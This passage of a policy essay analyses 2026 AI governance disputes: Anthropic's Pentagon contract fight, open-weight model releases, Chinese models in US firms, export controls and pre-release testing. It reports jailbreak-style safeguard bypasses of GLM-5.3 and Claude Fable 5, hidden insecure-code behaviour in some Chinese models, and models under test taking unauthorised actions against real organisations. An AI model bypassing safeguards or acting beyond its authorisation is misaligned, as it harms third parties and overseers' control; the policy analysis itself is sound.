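- strategic advice good enough for one state to outmanoeuvre all the others

He thinks no democracy should use mass surveillance or mass propaganda on its own people. He wants safeguards rather than a ban for autonomous weapons and strategic advice, which he finds harder to judge because they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy". Current Affairs quotes that phrase in an attack on his view of the world. His main fear about drones is that a few people could command an army without anyone else's cooperation.

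The rule is easy to accept but hard to apply, because democracies and autocracies both spy, keep secrets and conscript soldiers, and somebody has to decide which similarities matter. In the essay, Amodei wants laws to set many of the limits, but when the limits are in a contract, his company sets them.

### How the negotiations failed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. The terms for that version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret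 clearance and one of its four 2025 contracts with AI labs.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, it said, Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* adds that the company had offered to help improve such systems. It objected to surveillance because, it argued, existing law didn't address what AI makes possible. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to surveillance.

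On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Earlier that month, US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, accused him of having a "God complex" and said no private company should dictate the military's options, according to Lazarus (2026) in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*.

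Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second that the military needs it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, though he accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

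The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

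### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
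| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the label under the 2010 law | The exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Department won, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo justifying the label, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. It also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin also wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed.

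In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing authorised work. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

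The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the appeals court did not have to defend a government-wide ban or a boycott by contractors, and the 2018 law covers more people than the 2010 one. But if training a model to refuse some requests counts as a risk of manipulation under the 2018 law, a defence secretary could exclude almost any major lab, since they all do this. Anthropic said in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

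Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* gives Huawei and the Russian security firm Kaspersky as examples of those threats. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

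*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business unless a higher court overturns it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

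### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but said it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and AI-directed autonomous weapons. As safeguards, it would rely on existing laws cited in the contract, safety software it ran itself, and staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo in a statement by Anthropic.

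Amodei had a point about the original terms, because citing existing law gives no protection against what the law permits. The added clause gives more protection, though much depends on what counts as intentional. Safety software that OpenAI controls could, in principle, block a request during an operation, which is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon seems to have objected less to a supplier having technical control than to Anthropic openly insisting on a limit.

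Google and xAI also agreed to let the military use their AI for any lawful purpose. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks, which made each company easier to replace.

Michael also reportedly threatened to use export controls against labs that didn't cooperate. A lab can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but export controls could cut it off from all its foreign customers. The threat is believable because the government used such controls on Claude models in June. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that officials had removed America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly".

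Accepting the Pentagon's terms doesn't guarantee good relations either. Ball later joined OpenAI, and in July a senior administration official attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

### The argument for the elected government

Hegseth and Michael's case, put as strongly as possible, runs as follows:

1. Voters should be able to remove the people who decide how the country fights and spies.
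2. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not a company's chief executive.
3. Congress and the courts already set limits on war and surveillance.
4. A supplier that forbids a lawful use replaces those limits with its own.
5. Armed forces can't plan safely around a supplier's conscience, since war brings situations that no contract foresees.
6. The government should therefore insist on every lawful use, and treat a supplier that refuses as unreliable.

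This is a good argument for the Pentagon to demand such terms and buy elsewhere if it can't get them. But it doesn't show that a refusal is a "veto", as Hegseth called it. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon carried on and Palantir took on some of the work. A refusal comes close to a veto only if no other supplier has a good enough model, or if all of them refuse together. That didn't happen in 2026, though it could with so few frontier labs.

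The argument also doesn't justify punishment. If a supplier is unreliable, the government can end its contract. To ban the supplier from the rest of the government, or tell contractors to avoid it, the Pentagon needs a further reason, such as a risk that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. Lin found no evidence of that risk. The D.C. Circuit accepted the fear as reasonable, but only as grounds for keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain.

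### The argument for the supplier

Anthropic's side can be set out in the same way:

1. A company may choose what it sells and on what terms, and a government that dislikes the terms may go elsewhere.
2. The developer knows better than its customer where a model is likely to fail.
3. Many laws on surveillance date from a time when watching people took a lot of labour. AI removes that practical limit, so "lawful" now covers things that legislators never considered.
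4. Until the law catches up, a supplier's refusal is one of the few remaining checks.
5. A supplier may therefore decline some lawful uses, and the government may end the contract but not punish the refusal.

Anthropic's knowledge of its own model is a good reason to listen to the company about autonomous weapons. That knowledge is much less relevant to surveillance, where the company is making a judgement about privacy and power rather than warning that Claude would fail. Citizens and their representatives are at least as entitled to make that judgement as Anthropic is.

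The right to decline also protects suppliers whose values are quite different from Anthropic's. Another lab could refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan or investigate a politician its owner likes. Anyone who supports Anthropic's right to refuse should be willing to accept these refusals too. That is easier when there are several good suppliers, because then no single company's moral objections determine what the government can do.

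A company that risks losing one contract by refusing the military's terms can weigh the money against its principles. If the punishment for refusing could include losing every customer that also works for the military, the company may have little choice but to agree, and its competitors will notice. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. The supplier's argument is therefore stronger against punishment than for any particular restriction.

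### A lawful search through everyone's records

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys phone-location and web-browsing records from data brokers. It asks a model to profile all one million adults in an American city, recording where they worship, which protests they attend and whom they meet there.

The agency's lawyers might well call this legal. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress it didn't think the ruling covered data it had bought.

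Until recently the main obstacle was labour. If an analyst needs a day for each profile, a million profiles would take 4,000 analysts a working year of 250 days. A model could let a few people do the same work in much less time, without any change in the law.

The Pentagon's argument implies that the supplier should help, and that voters who dislike the project can elect people who will ban it. But secrecy would weaken the usual democratic checks on the project, as it would for a government-run AI project, so the supplier has a good reason to refuse.

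A harder objection for Anthropic is that Congress knew about the purchases. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a warrant for many of them, but the Senate never voted on it. One could conclude that elected representatives considered the practice and left it legal. But failing to ban the purchase of records is not the same as approving automatic profiles of a whole city.

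A lab's refusal also achieves little if another lab agrees to do the work. It may delay the work and draw public attention, but a lasting limit has to bind the agency whichever model it uses. Only Congress can set one that a president can't simply withdraw, because the executive branch can rewrite its own rules, including the national security directive of June 2026.

### A supplier that withdraws in wartime

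The Pentagon's argument is much stronger if a supplier cuts off the army's access to a model two weeks into a war because it thinks the army is misusing it. Commanders would have built their plans around the model, and soldiers may die before the army can replace it. The supplier could have refused to sell the model, but selling it led others to depend on it.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might interfere with a Claude model the Pentagon was already using. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Any supplier could do that, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

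A meeting in December 2025 gives the Pentagon a better example. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If missiles are minutes away and the only adequate defence is fully autonomous, a commander can't wait for the company to answer the phone. Anthropic has since said that operational decisions belong to the military, but granting exceptions by phone would involve it in those decisions. Writing an exception for missile defence into the contract beforehand would be much safer.

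The damage from withdrawing a model also depends on how quickly the military can switch to another. In August an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently integrated a Google model within four days of its release. But the Pentagon had allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing a model people already rely on takes much longer than adding one. It ordered that removal during the war with Iran, so in this dispute the customer, not the supplier, chose to withdraw a model in wartime.

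A contract could reduce the danger by giving the military a fixed period after any break with the supplier to keep using the last version it had approved. The supplier could still refuse to provide the next version.

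## Open models or restricted access

A supplier cannot withdraw an open-weight model from a customer who has downloaded it. That would suit a commander who fears losing access to a model in wartime, but it also means nobody can take the model back from a criminal.

People who argue about open models mostly disagree about which danger is worse. Some fear that a few companies and governments will control powerful AI and use it for their own benefit, so they want as many people as possible to have it. Others fear that the ability to hack power stations or design viruses will spread to anyone who wants it, so they want somebody to check models before they are released.

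### Why Kimi K3 started the argument

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the Internet Governance Project called the world's largest open-weight model. Park's *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line* reports that the model's 2.8 trillion weights followed on 27 July. Axios called the model a "double shock" because it performed as well as frontier models and anyone could download it. By 20 July the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

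Both sides could use Kimi K3 as evidence. Moonshot, a Chinese company, was giving away a very capable model, so limits on American open models might only send developers to Chinese ones. But the release also gave anyone access to dangerous abilities. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in that field in June. The director of the White House science office said on 22 July that Moonshot may have distilled American models on a large scale, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted. If it did, keeping those models closed had not prevented a competitor from copying some of their abilities.

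In a letter that Semafor obtained, Senator Tom Cotton asked the government to stop its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models and to "actively nurture" open AI in the United States.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

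1. Open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task.
2. They increase competition, so the gains from AI don't all go to a few companies.
3. Customers keep control of their data and can't get locked in to one provider.
4. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are as good.
5. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one goes wrong.
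6. The government should therefore fund computing power and shared data for developers, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

The signers do not mention China. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Supporters of open models base their safety claims on a comparison with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison only partly fits AI models. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read trillions of weights, so outsiders have to test how the model behaves and may miss rare problems. Repairs also spread differently, because people install a repaired program to protect themselves, while a hacker has no reason to install a model with better safeguards.

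OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on the first list of signatories. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Sam Altman's OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, because it doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model. The Internet Governance Project reports that OpenAI executives had also been privately warning officials about Chinese distillation. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Altman's support for open models is also hard to reconcile with the emergency brake he wants the government to hold. A government can stop a training run or switch off a model in a datacentre, but it can't stop copies on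 thousands of private computers. The two positions are compatible only while open models remain far enough behind the most advanced models to be safe.

### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case against concentrated control, first in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July and then in a 6,500-word essay in August. He wants everyone to have a "personal superintelligence", an extremely capable AI that works for its user. He argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so neither AI nor a small group of experts should decide for them. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He expects that if a few institutions control AI, everyone else will be worse off, however good those institutions' intentions. He wrote that "there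 is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

This works only if people control their own AI. Alongside the August essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that people can run and control on their own computers. But Meta would control an assistant that runs on its servers. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's policies let it train on nearly everything people type into its AI service, though it has added an incognito mode. Equal access wouldn't bring equal power either, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than a household can.

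Daly argues in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies pay for the harm their products cause, or fund public research. Some of these measures would restrain the few leading companies without giving everyone the strongest models.

Zuckerberg also makes exceptions to open release. He thinks wide access will improve cybersecurity, but for biological risks he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on how companies deploy advanced models. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". An independent board at Meta is now supposed to approve the safety criteria for releases. He and Dario Amodei both think some models may be too dangerous to publish, but they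 disagree about how many, and about whether a company's board or the government should decide.

### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and says the company has never asked for a ban on open weights.

His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and gain permanent military superiority. He argues that open weights have little to do with this and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second worry is that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He does think open weights add to this risk, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese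 models wouldn't help, since the people he fears are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses.

He asks for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Mandatory tests could still amount to a ban on the strongest open models. Regulators might, for example, prohibit the release of any model that can help an amateur make a virus. The developer of a closed model could add filters and watch for suspicious customers, but the developer of an open model would have to show that it stays safe after someone strips out its safeguards. That may require removing the dangerous ability altogether. Amodei would use testing to find out whether this is possible, and mentions new training methods that might help.

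A bigger problem is that an American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China will cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. Without such cooperation, the tests would mostly hold back American developers of open models, as the signers of the letter fear.

### Chinese models inside American companies

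The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they found at three companies:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
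- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming software, on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only after an outside developer recognised it.
- DoorDash has approved and made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models.

Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap". American companies also lack a good domestic alternative. In the latest ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

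In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) findings, the chairmen compare these models to the cheap telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress was warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because companies rename them and build them into other products.

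DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model might take six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Beijing can't switch them off because open weights can't be recalled. Beijing could still withhold later versions, and the chairmen cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects.

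*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components, and systematic tests of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a September bill that would take a similar approach, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

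These measures make sense as protection against dependence on China and against hidden behaviour. They offer much less protection against hackers, another of the chairmen's concerns, because an American open-weight model that was equally good at cyberattacks could not be recalled either.

### A model that finds software flaws

In 2026, developers tried both restricted and open release for models with advanced cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April, and that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu let anyone download GLM-5.3, which had a similar ability to build complete attacks. Zhipu had held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model.

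If a company releases a model that can find software flaws to everyone on the same day, attackers probably gain first. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a fix, test the fix and get people to install it. Defenders gain more later, when programmers can check new software before they release it. The value of giving defenders early access therefore depends on how quickly they act.

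Suppose that repairs are available at once. Careful owners fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, and slow owners fix half every year. These rates are invented, but they show how much the owner matters:

| Head start for defenders | Careful owners' systems still vulnerable | Slow owners' systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 85 percent | 97 percent |
| Five months | 18 percent | 75 percent |

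The longer delay protects most systems with careful owners but only a quarter of those with slow owners. Restricted access also prevents defenders the developer hasn't chosen from using the model to look for flaws in their own software, a drawback not included in the table.

A series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms, which came to light on 30 September, offers mixed evidence on whether to restrict open models. By 14 October the attacks had reached 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker had combined a Chinese hacking tool with open models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. But the attacker had also used xAI's Grok and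 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so limiting open models would not have removed every American product from the attack. Slow defence was also part of the problem. Regulators found security weaknesses at 130 of 555 firms, and considered relaxing rules on separating banks' networks so that banks could use more AI for defence.

A company that hosts its own model can close a hacker's account and improve the safeguards for every user at once. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can be cheap. The chairmen report that $4,400 was enough to cut GLM-5.3's refusals from about 95 percent of dangerous requests to between 3 and 6 percent. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, bypassed the model's original safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple tricks.

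The power to withdraw a model can also hurt defenders. The US government put two Claude models under export controls from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. A hospital that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it to look for flaws during that time.

The case for restriction is stronger in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A five-month head start would then achieve little, and publishing the weights would be a mistake that couldn't be undone.

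### What each company would gain

Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't weaken the letter's claims about access, competition and customers' control. Amodei, whose company sells a closed alternative, accepts most of them. The claim that openness makes AI safer has less support. It may become true for software once defenders have caught up, but the signers give no reason to think it holds for biological viruses.

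Zuckerberg may become less supportive of open models if Meta catches up with its closed rivals. But his warning about concentrated power doesn't depend on Meta's motives. The June suspension showed that one government order to one company could cut off users who had done nothing wrong.

Amodei deserves some credit for opposing a ban that would have removed cheap competitors from Anthropic's home market, although the limits he wants would also weaken them. Even readers who suspect his motives can accept his point that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, because Nvidia, Meta and the other signers concede it in their own letter.

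Together, these two concessions support publishing a model's weights unless it has dangerous abilities, and delaying the release if it does. For software flaws, the delay should last until defenders have had time to use the model, but for biological weapons it may have to be permanent.

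## Government testing before release

Publishing harmless AI models and holding back dangerous ones requires someone to test them before release. American policy on who should do the testing, and on what happens after a bad result, changed repeatedly in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a directive that took two models off the market.

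### Who can stop a release

Politicians and company heads use words like "testing" and "oversight" for at least four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Nothing, though it may let government testers try the model early | Only the developer |
| Outside audit | Let an independent evaluator check the model and the company's safety practices | Only the developer, though the evaluator may report what it finds |
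| Mandatory testing | Put the model through tests that the law requires | The government or a court, if the law lets it act on a bad result |
| Licensing | Get permission before releasing the model | The licensing agency, by refusing or by not answering |

People most often confuse mandatory testing with licensing. Under mandatory testing, the developer can release a model unless somebody objects in time, whereas licensing requires the agency's approval first. An agency that is slow or short of staff therefore lets dangerous models through under mandatory testing and holds up harmless ones under licensing.

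OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal rules eight days apart in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The institute likens Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, but those rules are a form of licensing, which is stricter than a power to block failures, because an airliner needs the agency's certificate before it can carry passengers.

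### From Mythos to a 30-day review

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. After that, federal testers depended on companies' consent. In May 2026 the administration announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to PPC Land (2026).

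By then Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic had held back in April because it was so good at finding software flaws, had changed the politics. O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that soon after Anthropic announced the model, the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. No law had required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, but the government had some say over who got it. Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission that it needed Washington's permission to share the model.

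A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to examine such models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry had argued the longer review would slow product releases. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, was one of the objectors. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed without ceremony on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

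The companies' objection to 90 days was reasonable, because closed models led the best open-weight model by only about that long in December. If every closed model had waited 90 days for the government, customers would have seen almost no gap, and Chinese developers would not have had to wait at all. A 30-day delay would take away about a third of that lead. Developers could lose less of it by handing over a model while they were still finishing their own tests, but only if the government accepted unfinished models.

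*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. It sets up classified tests only of a model's ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at this to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks and utilities, which can then use it to repair their systems. The public release may come later. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is supposed to coordinate how flaws are found and repaired.

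The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This reassured people who feared a permit system but left others dissatisfied. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the government must be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable security risk (CGTN, 2026). CGTN also contrasted the order with the European Union's binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part, and that the order provided no new money for the work.

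Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had the opposite worry. He supported a voluntary process but thought giving the NSA director so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against a company it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic.

### The June export controls

Londoño's worry soon looked reasonable. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the directive the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose.

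Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

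This account comes from Anthropic, whose best products had just gone offline, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But a developer can't fix a problem or contest a finding that nobody has described to it. The government's best defence is that it had no better tool. Officials need to act within hours if a model that hundreds of millions of people can use turns out to be dangerous, and Congress had given them no law written for that. Anthropic said in the same statement that it wanted such a law, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

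The Internet Governance Project wrote that the Commerce Department had done exactly what the June order promised not to do. This is accurate about the effect but less accurate about the law, because the order only denies that its own section creates a licensing power, and export controls rest on other legislation. The action on 12 June also doesn't fit any row of the table, because it was a recall and there was no published test for the model to fail.

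The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had already received permission to restore Mythos 5 for some cyber-defence partners. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

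These events changed what "voluntary" meant, because a lab that declines to share its next model now has to consider how the Commerce Department might respond. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to see a coherent strategy in an administration that had removed oversight in January 2025 and was turning to "ever more drastic levers of state power" by June 2026.

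### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for the voluntary review in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) could report that the framework existed but not what it contained. The White House explained it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others on 4 August and did not plan to publish it.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) describes part of the framework, based on sources. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies review the models. They asked for models as close to launch as possible, which makes it harder for a developer to run the review alongside its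 own tests.

People with differing views on regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said the work belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it.

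The NSA has a good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers would learn what the agency considers dangerous. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the deadline, the general threshold or the way to appeal.

### Break-ins during testing

During the summer, while Washington was designing a pre-release check, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's case involved an unreleased model. Some of the failures were human errors. In Meta's case, a contractor had set up the test environment wrongly.

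Government testers had trouble as well. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in July, models it was examining took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to find out what they could do without them, which also made the tests riskier.

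A review of launch-ready models mainly guards against what customers might do with them. It comes too late to prevent an accident in the lab, where staff may have been using the model for months. The August framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, but for 30 days at most. Amodei's September proposal to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees would do more to reduce this danger, because the evaluators would already be there during training and testing.

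### Hassabis's standards body and Sacks's light touch

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the industry pay for a standards body to test frontier models. The government would oversee the body and could later make its tests binding. The plan starts as what the table calls an outside audit and could become mandatory testing or licensing, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

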